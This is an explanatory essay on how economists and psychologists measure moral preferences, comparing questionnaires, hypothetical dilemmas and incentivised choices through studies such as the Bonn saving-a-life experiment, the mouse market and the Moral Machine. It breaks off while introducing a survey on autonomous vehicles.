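# Measuring moral preferences: what paid choices reveal about stated values

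## How moral preferences are measured

A moral preference is how a person ranks options based on the good or harm they do to others, or on whether the act itself is right. Economists and psychologists measure these preferences with instruments ranging from opinion questionnaires to experiments in which people give up real money. An experiment at the University of Bonn is a good starting point because most of the other instruments are small variations on it.

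In that experiment, a student at a computer chooses between taking 100 euros and having the researchers send 350 euros to Operation ASHA, a charity that treats tuberculosis in poor parts of India. The donation pays for five patients' treatment, which saves one life on average. Falk and Graeber introduced this saving-a-life choice in *Delayed negative effects of prosocial spending on happiness* (2020). Bénabou, Falk and colleagues later gave versions of it to 697 people in Bonn for *Eliciting Moral Preferences under Image Concerns* (2024).

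Bénabou and colleagues wanted a choice in which everyone would recognise one option as the more moral. Participants read that if they took the money, a person would die for lack of the donation. They also read that untreated tuberculosis kills 43% of patients, or about two in five. The researchers counted only one death among five people, because some of the five would have found treatment elsewhere and because they chose pessimistic figures where the evidence was uncertain. The donation is also much larger than any sum a participant could take home, so nobody could do more for the patients by taking the money and donating it later.

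Suppose the student has often told friends that a human life is worth far more than 100 euros. This is a stated preference, which is what a person says they value, approve of or would do. If the student then takes the cash, that choice implies that they value the donation at less than 100 euros. This is a revealed preference, which is what a person's choices imply they value.

The Bonn students made an incentivised choice, one that researchers carry out, or may carry out, with real money, donations or harm. In a hypothetical choice, a researcher would only have described the offer and asked the student to imagine it, and the answer would have had no consequences for anyone. The students read in their instructions, "This is not a thought experiment." In each session, the researchers drew one pair of participants at random and carried out only that pair's decisions. With about 19 people in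 a session, each had roughly one chance in ten that their decision would count.

### Asking people

The cheapest instrument is the attitude questionnaire, in which respondents read statements or descriptions of acts and rate them on a scale. The Bonn experiment included a very short one. In some sessions, a committee of three students rated each participant's choice from 1, "very immoral", to 5, "very moral". Questionnaires often use vignettes, short descriptions of a case in which the researchers vary one detail at a time to see which detail changes people's opinions. Bunel and Tovar (2019), in *Profit vs Morality*, used vignettes to study how much considerations of profit change people's views on discrimination.

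Questionnaires can cover any subject, including acts that the respondent will never have the chance to commit. However, ratings have no natural unit, so a rating of 5 for the donation doesn't show whether the respondent would give up 20 euros for it, or 200.

A hypothetical dilemma comes closer to a decision. The respondent imagines a situation with two options, each with something against it, and says which they would choose or which is right. People can answer those two questions differently. A researcher could turn the saving-a-life choice into a hypothetical dilemma by opening with "Imagine that" and leaving out the money. The great advantage is that researchers can ask about choices no university would let them stage, such as whom to kill. But the answer changes nothing, so the respondent has no material reason to think hard or be candid, though they also have none to lie.

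### Choices that cost something

In the dictator game, one participant receives a sum of money, such as 10 euros, and decides how much to give to another participant, who has no say. A "dictator" who gives 3 euros appears to prefer a split of seven and three to every other available split, including keeping all 10. This interpretation assumes that the choice reflects a stable ranking. *Moral Costs and Rational Choice Theory* describes a test of that assumption with more than 325 dictators in a series of allocation games. It tested the contraction axiom, under which a person who picks an option from a long menu should still pick it when a few of the other options are no longer available. The dictators' choices violated the axiom, which makes it hard to infer a fixed ranking from a single decision.

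The saving-a-life choice resembles a dictator game with a distant recipient and a fixed gift. Its simplest form uses direct elicitation, in which each participant makes one take-it-or-leave-it choice at a fixed price, here 100 euros. Bénabou and colleagues chose that price partly because they expected some participants to choose each option, and partly because of their budget, since every decision they carried out would cost them either 100 or 350 euros.

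Direct elicitation is easy to understand but yields little information about each person. A student who picks the donation might value it at 101 euros or at 10,000. Across a group, the researcher learns what share of people value the donation at 100 euros or more, but not how their values are distributed above or below that amount.

To measure how much each person values a donation, researchers can ask them to name a price, but people usually have a reason to misstate it. A buyer at a flea market, for example, understates what a lamp is worth to them because the seller may charge whatever they admit to. In *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method* (1964), Becker, DeGroot and Marschak described a way to avoid this problem, now called the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method. The respondent states the most they would give up for the donation, and a computer or a wheel of fortune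 then produces a random price. If the price is no higher than the stated amount, the donation goes ahead and the respondent gives up that price. If it is higher, there is no donation and the respondent keeps the money. The stated amount determines whether the donation goes ahead but not the price, so respondents cannot lower the price by understating what they would give up.

In *The moral preferences of investors*, Bonnefon, Landier and colleagues (2025) used the method to measure moral preferences about companies. Participants bid online for shares in invented firms, some of which gave part of their profits to a charity while others took money away from it. A spinning wheel set the price between 0 and 2 dollars. Because the rule is unfamiliar, participants could bid only if they got a perfect score on a quiz about who would pay what to whom. In the first round of the experiment, 369 of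 448 people did.

A price list measures the same thing in a way that people find easier. The respondent makes a series of choices at rising prices, and the researchers carry out one of those choices, drawn at random. In Bonn the list had 21 rows, each offering a choice between the donation and an amount of cash, which rose from 0 to 200 euros in steps of 10. Most people who care somewhat about the patients will choose the donation in the early rows and later switch to the cash. The row where they switch shows, to within 10 euros, what the donation is worth to them.

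*Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects* (Healy, 2020) uses the example of a cheeseburger to show how choice lists relate to the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak (BDM) method. Each of the list's 2,000 rows offers a choice between the burger and an amount of money, from one cent up to 20 dollars. Filling in every row would be tedious, so the participant just names the amount at which they would switch from the burger to the money, and the experimenter fills in the rows. Naming the switch point on such a fine list is equivalent to the BDM method and gives participants the same incentives.

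### Why a random price rewards the truth

A method is incentive-compatible if respondents do best by answering truthfully. Someone who values the donation at exactly 70 euros would give up 69 euros for it but not 71. They could state the true value of 70, exaggerate it to 120, or understate it as 40. The table shows what they would end up with after each answer at four possible prices.

| Price drawn | Claims 40 | Claims 70 (the truth) | Claims 120 |
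|---|---|---|---|
| 30 euros | donation, worth 70 | donation, worth 70 | donation, worth 70 |
| 50 euros | 50 in cash | donation, worth 70 | donation, worth 70 |
| 95 euros | 95 in cash | 95 in cash | donation, worth 70 |
| 150 euros | 150 in cash | 150 in cash | 150 in cash |

Lying changes the outcome only when the price falls between the true value and the claim, and then it always leaves the person worse off. Say the true value is 70 euros. A person who claims 120 when the price is 95 gives up 95 euros for something worth 70 to them, a loss of 25. A person who claims 40 when the price is 50 takes the 50 euros and forgoes something worth 70, a loss of 20.

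Healy's general argument takes the questions one at a time. When a die roll selects which of six either/or answers counts, lying on the third question matters only if the die shows three, and the liar then gets the option they like less. Truthful answers are therefore at least as good whatever the die shows, and better if it shows three. The argument requires only that people do not prefer a gamble that is sometimes worse and never better, a condition Healy calls monotonicity. It holds however much they dislike risk.

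Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2018), in *Incentives in Experiments*, proved that if researchers assume only this, paying for one randomly chosen decision is essentially the only incentive-compatible scheme. If every row were paid, a participant who had already triggered ten donations in the first ten rows might feel entitled to some cash in the eleventh, and the eleventh answer would no longer show what a single donation is worth to them. Even with one random draw, people may treat the whole list as a single large decision, as Healy reports from an earlier experiment, which weakens the case for reading each row as a separate choice.

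The penalty for lying is also small, so the incentive to tell the truth is weak. Bénabou and colleagues calculate the expected loss from an exaggerated claim by multiplying the chance that the price falls between the true value and the claim by the average overpayment when it does. If every price from 0 to 200 euros is equally likely, someone whose true value is 70 but who claims 120 has a 50-in-200 chance of overpaying, by 25 euros on average, for an expected loss of 6.25 euros. By the same calculation, the understated claim of 40 costs 2.25 euros. In general, the expected loss is the square of the misstatement divided by 400, so small lies cost almost nothing. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that the researchers carry out the decision, the expected loss from the exaggeration falls to about 0.63 euros.

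Everything in the table also depends on the assumption that the respondent cares only about the outcome (who gets the money, whether the patients get treatment) and not about how the answer makes them look. Bénabou and colleagues show that, under this assumption, direct elicitation and the price list agree, and both reveal the person's true preference. But a person with image concerns, who wants to look good to others or to themselves, may find that claiming 120 is well worth 6.25 euros.

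### Consequences and duties

All of these methods treat the donation as something with a price, but whether a person thinks of it that way depends on their ethics. Consequentialists judge an act only by its results. The most familiar are utilitarians, who believe the right act is the one that produces the most happiness or welfare, whoever enjoys it. Deontologists judge an act by whether it follows a duty or rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes the best-known versions of this view, in which some acts are forbidden however good their effects, even if committing one would prevent several others of the same kind.

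The standard example of a hypothetical dilemma is the trolley problem. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) imagined a runaway tram whose driver can do nothing except choose between two narrow tracks. There are five workmen on the first track and a single workman on the second, and the tram will kill anyone in its way. Foot compared the driver with a judge in a town where rioters will kill five hostages unless the court punishes someone for a crime. The judge can save the hostages only by framing an innocent person and having them executed. Each case trades one life for five, yet Foot thought it obvious that the driver should steer towards the one man, and expected most readers to be appalled at the idea of the judge framing an innocent person.

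Foot explained the difference between the driver and the judge by arguing that people's duty not to harm is generally stricter than their duty to help. The driver will injure someone whatever happens and should injure as few people as possible, but the judge would injure someone in order to help others. Later philosophers sharpened the contrast by imagining a bystander who can stop the trolley only by pushing a fat man into its path. A consequentialist who accepts the story as told, with no further effects, has to approve of the push, while many deontologists would forbid it.

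Survey researchers like such cases because the answers seem to sort people by moral theory. But a person may refuse to push because they doubt that a body would stop a tram, which is a worry about consequences. The trolley problem also leaves out the chooser's own interests, which are central to the saving-a-life choice. A generous person and a selfish one could give the same answer about the tram but choose differently when 100 euros is at stake.

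The two kinds of ethics should lead to different choices when money is offered. A consequentialist who values the donation at 70 euros will switch to the cash once the amount on the price list exceeds 70. Someone who believes it is wrong to accept any sum in exchange for a life will never switch, but a list that ends at 200 euros cannot distinguish that person from someone who would switch at 250.

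Bonnefon and colleagues found another way to distinguish the motives. Suppose a company earns one dollar per share, gives 40 cents to charity and pays 60 cents as a dividend. In their model, a fully attentive bidder offers *s* + (α − β)*c*, where *s* is the dividend, *c* is the donation, α is the weight the bidder puts on the donation when they own the share, and β is the weight when they do not. If the donation happens no matter who buys the share, α equals β for a pure consequentialist, who bids 60 cents. A bidder who cares only about owning a share in a generous company has a β of zero. If their α is one half, they bid 80 cents.

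The researchers then changed the rule so that the charity got its money only if the participant bought the share. Under this rule the optimal bid is *s* + α*c*, and a consequentialist should bid more than before. Any difference in bids between the two conditions measures β, the consequentialist part of the motive. In the main experiment, bids did not differ materially. Bonnefon and colleagues call the other motive deontological, but they use the word loosely, because a person can enjoy owning a piece of a decent company without recognising any duty to do so.

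### Four views on which measure to trust

Researchers disagree about which measure to believe when a questionnaire, an imagined dilemma and a paid choice give different results for the same person. Many economists hold that only choices that require giving something up reveal moral preferences, because anyone can say the right thing when it requires no sacrifice. Other researchers think a person's considered judgment is a better guide to their values, since a paid choice may reflect temptation or haste. A third group distrusts paid choices because people will spend money to look good to others or to themselves. The most sceptical view is that people often have no settled preference to measure, and that the question and the situation determine their answers.

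## The view that only costly choices reveal moral preferences

Many experimental economists trust what people do with money over what they say about their values, because stating a value costs nothing. The Bonn student who tells friends that a life is worth far more than 100 euros earns some approval and gives up nothing until the choice involves real money.

Researchers can also compare prices across people, which they cannot do with ratings. The comparison is imperfect, since 100 euros means less to a rich student than to a poor one.

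The approach goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 to study consumers through the choices they make. A shopper who can afford either of two baskets and takes the first has revealed a preference for it. To be consistent, the same shopper should not take the second basket on another day when the first is still affordable. Sydney Afriat and Hal Varian later worked out which sets of choices a person with one stable ranking could make.

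Samuelson's approach requires goods with prices, but a tuberculosis patient's survival has no market price. The random-price method that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak described in 1964 let experimenters put a price on anything they could deliver, and gave participants a reason to state their true limit.

### What people say they would pay

The evidence economists cite most often is hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say they would pay and what they pay when researchers collect the money. The problem became pressing after the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, when lawyers had to put a cost on cleaning up the oil and protecting Alaska's animals (Crane, 2018, *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to spend*). The continued existence of a species has no market price, and Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012) note in *Truth in Consequentiality* that surveys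 are widely seen as the only way to measure what it is worth to people.

Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2020), in *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias*, collected 462 comparisons of stated and actual payments from 87 studies. Stated payments were on average 2.11 times actual ones, but a few comparisons with very large gaps pull up that average. The median ratio was 1.41, so a typical survey overstates payment by about 40%. For public goods, such as clean water or wildlife, which people can enjoy whether or not they pay, the median was 1.39, and one comparison in ten exceeded 4.02. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, a review of 159 comparisons, reports a higher average ratio of 3.2.

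Charitable giving shows a gap too. *Altruism costs* reports a donation experiment in which participants who gave real money made different decisions from those who only imagined giving it. Women who imagined giving were willing to pay more than women who gave real money. But some studies find no gap. Aoki and Akai (2022), in *Testing hypothetical bias in a choice experiment*, asked people in Japan to choose among mandarin oranges with different prices and carbon footprints. Participants who made real purchases paid 0.53 yen per gram of carbon saved, and those who answered a hypothetical survey in the laboratory offered 0.52.

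Researchers have tried to close the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay by warning them about it, a technique called cheap talk. Before answering, respondents read that people tend to overstate what they would pay, and are asked to answer as if the money were real. In one recent questionnaire about meat patties, respondents read that 80% of people in an earlier study had said they would buy a product, but only 43% bought it once it was on sale.

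The warnings help somewhat. According to Crane, Penn and Hu's analysis of 131 studies, *Understanding hypothetical bias* (2018), found that warnings reduced the gap by 41%. But Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga (2025) examined twelve tests in *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice experiments* and found that the warning worked in three, had mixed effects in four and failed in five. Some of the failures may have occurred because there was little bias to correct. Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual hypothetical bias*, found that warnings do more when the bias is larger, and in Aoki and Akai's study of oranges, one of the five failures, there was nothing for a warning to correct. A harder problem is that many tests compare warned respondents only with unwarned ones. Without a third group spending real money, nobody can tell whether a lower figure from the warned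 group is closer to what people would really pay or too low.

### Making the answer count

The other remedy is to make the survey consequential. A survey is consequential for respondents who care about the policy in question and believe their answers might influence it. Vossler and colleagues proved that such respondents do best by voting truthfully if four conditions hold, which they drew from earlier work by Richard Carson and Theodore Groves:

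- The respondent cares about the outcome.
- The authorities can make voters pay if the project goes ahead.
- The question is a yes-or-no vote on a single project.
- More yes votes never make the project less likely, and sometimes make it more likely.

The proof is short. A false vote changes the voter's expected well-being by

(change in the project's probability) × (value of the project at its stated cost − value of doing nothing).

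For someone who wants the project, the second term is positive and a false "no" can only lower the probability or leave it unchanged, so the product is zero or negative. For someone who does not want the project, the second term is negative and a false "yes" can only raise the probability or leave it unchanged, so the product is again zero or negative. As with the price list, the loss may be tiny, since one vote among thousands barely changes the probability.

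Vossler and colleagues then tested the idea in Quebec, where they asked citizens to vote on planting rows of trees on farmland. Three groups voted with real money under different rules for turning votes into plantings, including one group that did not know the rule. A fourth group paid nothing and answered a survey, knowing that the researchers would pass their answers on to policymakers. The three paying groups put statistically equivalent values on the trees, but the survey group's values differed. The difference disappeared when the researchers counted only respondents who thought their answers had more than a weak chance of influencing policy.

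That last result is encouraging but not conclusive, because the researchers did not assign people to believe in their own influence, and those who did believe may have been more careful respondents anyway. Carson, Groves and List (2013) provide independent support in *Consequentiality*, which reports a field experiment in which people voted on providing a public good. The votes fitted the theory, and Carson and colleagues came to doubt that laboratory studies using questions whose answers have no consequences show much about well-designed surveys.

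If they are right, the economists' case needs a small amendment to say that people answer honestly because their answers have consequences, and that collecting money on the spot is only the surest way to create those consequences. But a yes-or-no vote, like any single offer at a fixed price, gives researchers little information about each person, and Lewis, Richardson and Schuhmann (2025) warn that estimates based on such votes can be imprecise and unreliable.

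### Is generosity consistent?

Even a paid choice reveals a preference only if there is a stable ranking behind it. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) tested whether giving meets that standard, using the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), a version of Samuelson's consistency check. They had 176 economics students play a series of dictator games, dividing tokens between themselves and an anonymous partner. The cost of generosity varied because a token could be worth more points to one of them than to the other. Each point was worth 10 cents, and the researchers carried out one randomly chosen decision per student.

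Suppose a student has 60 tokens, each worth two points if kept and one point if passed to a partner. The student keeps 10 and passes 50, so the student gets 20 points and the partner gets 50. In another round, each token is worth one point if kept and two if passed. The student keeps 50 and passes 10, so the student gets 50 points and the partner gets 20. In each round, the student could have achieved the other round's result with 15 tokens to spare. No stable ranking of outcomes, selfish or generous, can explain both choices.

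Only 18 of the 176 students broke at least one consistency axiom, and a tiny change to one choice would have made most of them consistent. Just three had violations that Andreoni and Miller considered serious. The test was hard to pass by luck. In a simulation of people who divided their tokens at random, 78% broke the axioms over eight rounds and 95% over eleven.

The students were consistent in very different ways. About 23% kept everything, 14% always equalised the payoffs, and 6% gave the tokens to whoever would get more points from them, as a utilitarian would. The rest fell somewhere in between. In *Giving according to GARP*, a look back at the experiment, Eckel (2021) concludes that people respond to the price of giving much as they respond to the price of goods.

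Andreoni and Miller varied prices and budgets within a fixed setting, and they allowed that changing the rules, the framing or the degree of anonymity could shift preferences. Their result therefore supports the economists' view for one situation at a time. It seems to conflict with the finding, from more than 325 dictators, that people change their choice when a few unchosen options are removed from the menu, but the two experiments tested different things.

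### The price of a mouse

Falk and Szech (2013), in *Morals and Markets*, used the method on a moral good that most people recognise. Participants could take 10 euros and let a mouse die, or refuse the money and save the mouse. The mice were real surplus laboratory animals that were due to die unless a participant saved them. The researchers bought the saved mice and looked after them. Before choosing, participants watched a video of mice suffocating in poisonous gas.

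Of 124 people who decided alone, 46% took the money. Other participants traded in pairs, with a "seller" and a "buyer" splitting 20 euros. If they agreed on a split, the mouse died. Over ten rounds, 72% of sellers accepted 10 euros or less at least once. In a larger market with seven buyers and nine sellers, 76% were willing to trade and the average price fell to 5.10 euros, according to The Local's *Mice games reveal why we sell out our morals* (2013). Falk and Szech concluded that markets tend to lower moral values.

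Within months, Luetge and Rusch (2013) objected to the conclusion in *The Systematic Place of Morals in Markets*. They accepted the experimental comparison but not the generalisation to markets as such. They argued that real markets operate under very different rules and that some punish bad behaviour, for example by lowering the returns of vendors who discriminate against customers. Falk and Szech replied that they were interested in harm to third parties, who have no part in the trade. Traders who see others trading learn that it is normal. They can also share the guilt with a partner, or tell themselves that someone else would make the deal if they did not.

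In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) noticed that Falk and Szech's result might have a simpler explanation. Participants who decided alone chose once, while traders had ten rounds and the analysis used each trader's lowest price, so traders had more chances to record a low one. Bartling and colleagues varied the market and the number of rounds separately. Their participants, students in Zurich, could take up to 20 francs for themselves or have the researchers donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery. The table shows the share who would give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

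| | One round | Ten rounds, by lowest price | Ten rounds, by median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No market | 41.2% | 69.4% | 57.1% |
| Market | 41.8% | 74.5% | 56.6% |

Bartling and colleagues reproduced Falk and Szech's gap almost exactly when they compared one round without a market to ten rounds with one. When they held the number of rounds constant, the market made no significant difference. They claim only that neither experiment shows that markets erode morals, not that markets never do.

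Why repetition has this effect matters more for measuring moral preferences. Outside the market, 41 of the 98 people who played ten rounds named the same price every time, and their answers matched those of people who chose once. The other 57 changed their price at least once. Of these, 89% would give up the donation for 10 francs or less going by their lowest price, but only 42% would going by their highest. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people who did a good deed in one round may have felt entitled to act worse later. The terms of the offer had not changed, yet more than half of the participants put different prices on the same surgery within an hour and a half. The group's average stayed fairly stable from round to round. We may therefore learn a good deal about a population from one paid choice per person, but rather little about each individual.

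### What a price is a price for

A precise price can also leave unclear what people are paying for. Bonnefon and colleagues found that investors bid about the same whether or not their own purchase triggered the donation. An economist who treated their premium for a generous company as the value they placed on the charity's work would have measured the wrong thing, even with real money and an incentive-compatible method.

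Investors are another exception to hypothetical bias. Engler, Gutsche and Ziegler (2025), in *Does the willingness to pay for sustainable investments differ ...?*, compared imagined and paid decisions among more than 2,100 private investors in Germany and France. Willingness to pay for sustainable investments was not significantly higher when the choices were imaginary.

### Small stakes and life outside the laboratory

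The sums in most of these experiments are small. Students in Andreoni and Miller's first four sessions went home with an average of $9.60. Critics doubt that such choices show much about how people act when a job or a house is at stake, or when no researcher is in the room. Wuyang Hu, who led one of the large reviews of hypothetical bias with Jerrod Penn, shares some of this doubt and told Crane that researchers should treat even "real" spending in experiments with caution, because participants may know that someone is observing them and a mock shop differs from a real one. The true gap between what people say and what they do could be larger than the studies suggest.

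The amount of money offered clearly affects what people choose. Falk and Szech also ran a version of the mouse experiment with a price list that went up to 50 euros. Only 27.1% of participants refused every amount, according to a passage from the paper quoted on the web page *Markets Tempt*, whereas 54% had refused the single offer of 10 euros. Many people who seem principled when offered 10 euros would accept a slightly larger amount.

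Defenders can reply that a price list is the right tool for discovering this, and that paid choices only need to be better evidence than talk. *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical* cites studies in which paid choices predicted actual market behaviour better than hypothetical answers did. Penn and Hu found that students, the usual participants, were no less reliable than other people. Andreoni and Miller could predict the results of other researchers' experiments from their students' choices, although those experiments were also done in laboratories.

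Comparisons with behaviour outside the laboratory do not always favour paid experiments over surveys, though. Economists can infer what people will pay for clean air or a nearby park from house prices, or from the time and money they spend travelling to a place. Vossler and colleagues report that surveys about such goods give values generally comparable to those inferred from this behaviour. Buying a house costs far more than any choice an experimenter can offer, so these surveys did rather well by the economists' own standard.

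## The view that considered judgment shows values better than paid choice

Many philosophers and moral psychologists would say that copying answers in an exam shows something about a student's self-control but rather little about the student's values. The student may sincerely believe that copying is wrong, feel guilty about it, support the rule against cheating and think the university should punish people who break it. An observer who saw only the exam would miss all this and conclude that the student values a good mark above honesty.

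People who hold this view trust considered judgments more than paid choices. Considered judgments are the views people hold after thinking calmly, with the facts in hand and their own interests set aside. A choice with money at stake also reflects everything else influencing the person at that moment. When students choose between taking 100 euros and donating to save a life, one might take the money because the rent is due, another because easy cash is hard to resist, and another because they doubt the charity will treat anyone. All of them may still agree that donating is the better act. People can also avoid learning facts that would make an enjoyable choice look wrong, and so behave worse than their own principles suggest.

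### Sen's objection

In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen attacked inferring people's values from their choices. Economists who follow Samuelson say that a person "prefers" whatever they choose, and then assign it a higher utility than the options they rejected. Sen points out that by these definitions, an egoist and a "raving altruist" both maximise their own utility if they choose consistently.

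Sen distinguished two motives that this use of "preference" does not separate. Someone who feels sick on hearing of torture and acts to stop it is acting from sympathy, because the victims' suffering makes them worse off too. Someone who feels no worse but thinks torture is wrong, and is ready to do something about it, is acting from commitment. *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012), a commentary on the essay, quotes his line that commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare".

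Suppose two students in Bonn both choose the donation. One would be miserable thinking about the patient who died if she took the money. The other would sleep soundly either way but believes that nobody should take 100 euros rather than save a patient's life. The experimenter records the same choice for both, although the first student would rather never have heard about the patients and might skip the instructions next time. Asking the students how they felt afterwards might not reveal their motives. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, argues that the two motives differ in the reason for acting, regardless of the welfare the person expects to gain.

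People also have opinions about their own preferences. Someone who always orders the lamb may wish they liked vegetarian food more. Sen proposed describing moral judgments as a ranking of rankings. The diner ranks lamb first, but thinks a ranking with the vegetarian dish first would be better. A price list would detect only the taste for lamb. Sen concluded that evidence of commitment has to include introspection and discussion as well as observed choices.

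In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) later extended the objection to the consistency tests that economists use to check for a stable ranking. He argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives or norms. For example, a dictator who can keep 10, 8 or 6 euros might keep 8, then keep 6 when the experimenter withdraws the 10-euro option. This violates the contraction axiom, since 8 euros was still available. But both choices would fit a rule of never taking the largest amount on offer.

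Experimenters can separate some motives by varying the rules of a paid choice. In the investor study, for example, the researchers made the charity's money depend on the participant's purchase. Sen's conclusion is therefore a little too strong, but the researchers still needed a theory of what investors might care about before they could design that test or interpret the bids.

### Manifest and true preferences

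John Harsanyi, an economist and a utilitarian, drew a related distinction between manifest and true preferences in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977). A person's behaviour shows their manifest preferences, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Their true preferences are the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Harsanyi thought moral theory should count only true preferences, but they still had to be the person's own. On his account, saying that people want something bad for them means that it conflicts with what they want at a deeper level.

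Harsanyi also held that everyone has two sets of preferences. Personal preferences guide everyday behaviour and give extra weight to oneself, one's family and one's friends. Moral preferences give everyone's interests the same weight, and they guide a person's thinking only in the "possibly very rare" moments when that person adopts an impartial attitude. To find them, Harsanyi suggested imagining a choice between two societies with an equal chance of ending up in any position in either. If a society has *n* members whose levels of well-being are U₁, U₂ and so on up to Uₙ, a rational chooser will pick the society with the higher value of

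(U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / *n*.

This is the average well-being of its members, which is why Harsanyi thought that impartial people would be utilitarians.

The same test works for the saving-a-life choice if we treat the student and the five patients as a society of six. If the student took the cash, someone who did not know which of the six they were would have a one-in-six chance of gaining 100 euros and a one-in-six chance of dying for lack of treatment. Hardly anyone would accept that gamble. A student who would refuse it but takes the 100 euros anyway has revealed a personal preference, while still holding a moral preference that the experiment has not measured.

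Harsanyi's argument weakens the case for paid choices more than it strengthens the case for surveys. Harsanyi defines true preferences as what people would want under conditions no laboratory can fully create. A survey answer given in ten seconds on a phone may rest on the same false beliefs and careless reasoning as an impulse purchase.

### Imagined cases as controlled experiments

Philosophers also like imaginary cases because they can change one detail and hold everything else fixed. They can describe two cases that differ only in whether one man's death is the means of saving five people or a side effect of saving them, and see whether people's verdicts change. Two real accidents would also differ in who the people were, how certain the deaths were and what the law required. Leaving out money serves the same purpose. If respondents gain nothing from either answer, greed cannot explain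 why they approve of one act and condemn the other.

Critics usually object that imagined dilemmas are too unlikely and artificial to show how people behave. Some evidence supports them, including an experiment in which answers to imagined trolley problems failed to predict whether people would shock one mouse to spare five. Defenders of the method reply that predicting behaviour is only one aim of moral psychology. Imagined dilemmas show what people think the moral rules of their community are, what they think those rules should be, and how they judge others. Almost nobody will face a trolley problem, but people judge other people's decisions all the time and use those judgments when they choose friends or vote.

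This is a good defence of asking the questions, but it also supports part of the economists' case, because a person's view of how others should act may be a poor guide to what that person would give up.

In *Ethical theory and utilitarianism*, the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare raised a more awkward problem for thought experiments. He distinguished two levels of moral thinking: following general principles learned in childhood, and reasoning about which principles are worth teaching. The learned principles give the right result on nearly all the occasions people will meet. Good people hold them so firmly that they will do the wrong thing on some very unusual occasion, but Hare did not think this counted against the principles or against utilitarianism. On this view, someone who refuses to push a man in front of a trolley may only be showing how firmly they hold the principles they were taught.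 Isolating one feature of a case more cleanly may also take the case further from the situations those principles were meant for.

### When money changes the question

Suppose a researcher asks two witnesses how much money they would want for lying under oath. One says 5,000 euros and the other says 50,000. The answers show who would be cheaper to bribe, but both witnesses may think perjury equally wrong. A third witness, who replies that testimony is not for sale, has expressed a moral view by refusing to name a price.

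People think that votes and friendships should not be traded for money, and some think the same of human life. Participants cannot express this view on a price list, since someone who turns down every amount may just have a price above the highest amount listed. The offer may also change how participants see the decision. Someone who would have thought about a tuberculosis patient may start to think about whether 100 euros is a good deal.

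Economists reasonably reply that saving a life costs money even when people refuse to put a price on it. A charity with 3,500 euros can treat 50 patients at the price given to the Bonn students, and it must turn away any others. A respondent who says that life is beyond price does not help the charity decide how to spend the money.

### The Moral Machine

The largest collection of moral judgments about imagined cases comes from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a driverless car should kill. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 40 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories. According to Vice, more than two million people took part.

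Each question shows a car whose brakes have failed and two possible outcomes. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) reproduces a question in which either some pedestrians or some passengers will die. The pedestrians are crossing on a green light and include a female doctor and a cat. The passengers include a male executive, an elderly man, an elderly woman and a girl. The visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer.

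The website applies the idea of a controlled experiment on a huge scale by varying the features of the cases at random. This lets researchers estimate the effect of each feature without assuming anything about how people combine them (*Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, 2023). *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) lists nine features. Six are the possible victims' species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status. The other three are whether the victims are obeying the law, whether they are inside the car, and whether the car has to swerve to spare them. The score for each feature is the difference between two probabilities. If young characters survived 70% of the time and old ones 30%, the score for age would be 0.4.

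The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Awad and colleagues also found that countries fell into three broad clusters, and that the differences correlated with the countries' institutions and cultural traits. Harsanyi would have taken this as a warning, since he noted that people who grew up in slave-holding or caste societies mostly felt a clear intuition that those arrangements were right. Forty million choices can show that an intuition is common, but not that it would hold up under argument.

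Critics have focused on the format, which makes visitors choose a victim. *What should AI see?* (2022) recounts that some of the pairs, such as athletes and overweight people, caused particular offence. Many people may want the car to ignore such differences. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) reports that when researchers offered a neutral option in similar dilemmas, a significant proportion of participants took it. The website may therefore overstate some preferences.

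A made-up example shows how large the error could be. Suppose that, out of 100 people, 30 firmly want to spare the young, 10 firmly want to spare the old, and 60 think age should not matter but would reluctantly pick the young if forced to choose. With a neutral option, the young lead by 20 percentage points. Without one, they lead by 80 points, 90 to 10, because the 60 reluctant choices count the same as firm preferences.

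Awad described the project's original purpose as purely descriptive, according to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022). But *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* used about 18 million of the comparisons, from 1.3 million people, to build a program that chooses between outcomes in new dilemmas. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects that respondents may be expressing personal desires and prejudices rather than values such as equality and justice, and that cars built on their answers would inherit the bias. The 1.3 million people answered about 14 questions each and could click through them all without giving a reason or hearing an objection, so their answers are far from considered judgments.

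### A car for other people

Visitors to the Moral Machine decide what happens to strangers, but in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) asked people to imagine themselves in the car. They ran six online surveys with about 1,900 US residents in total and paid each participant 25 cents.

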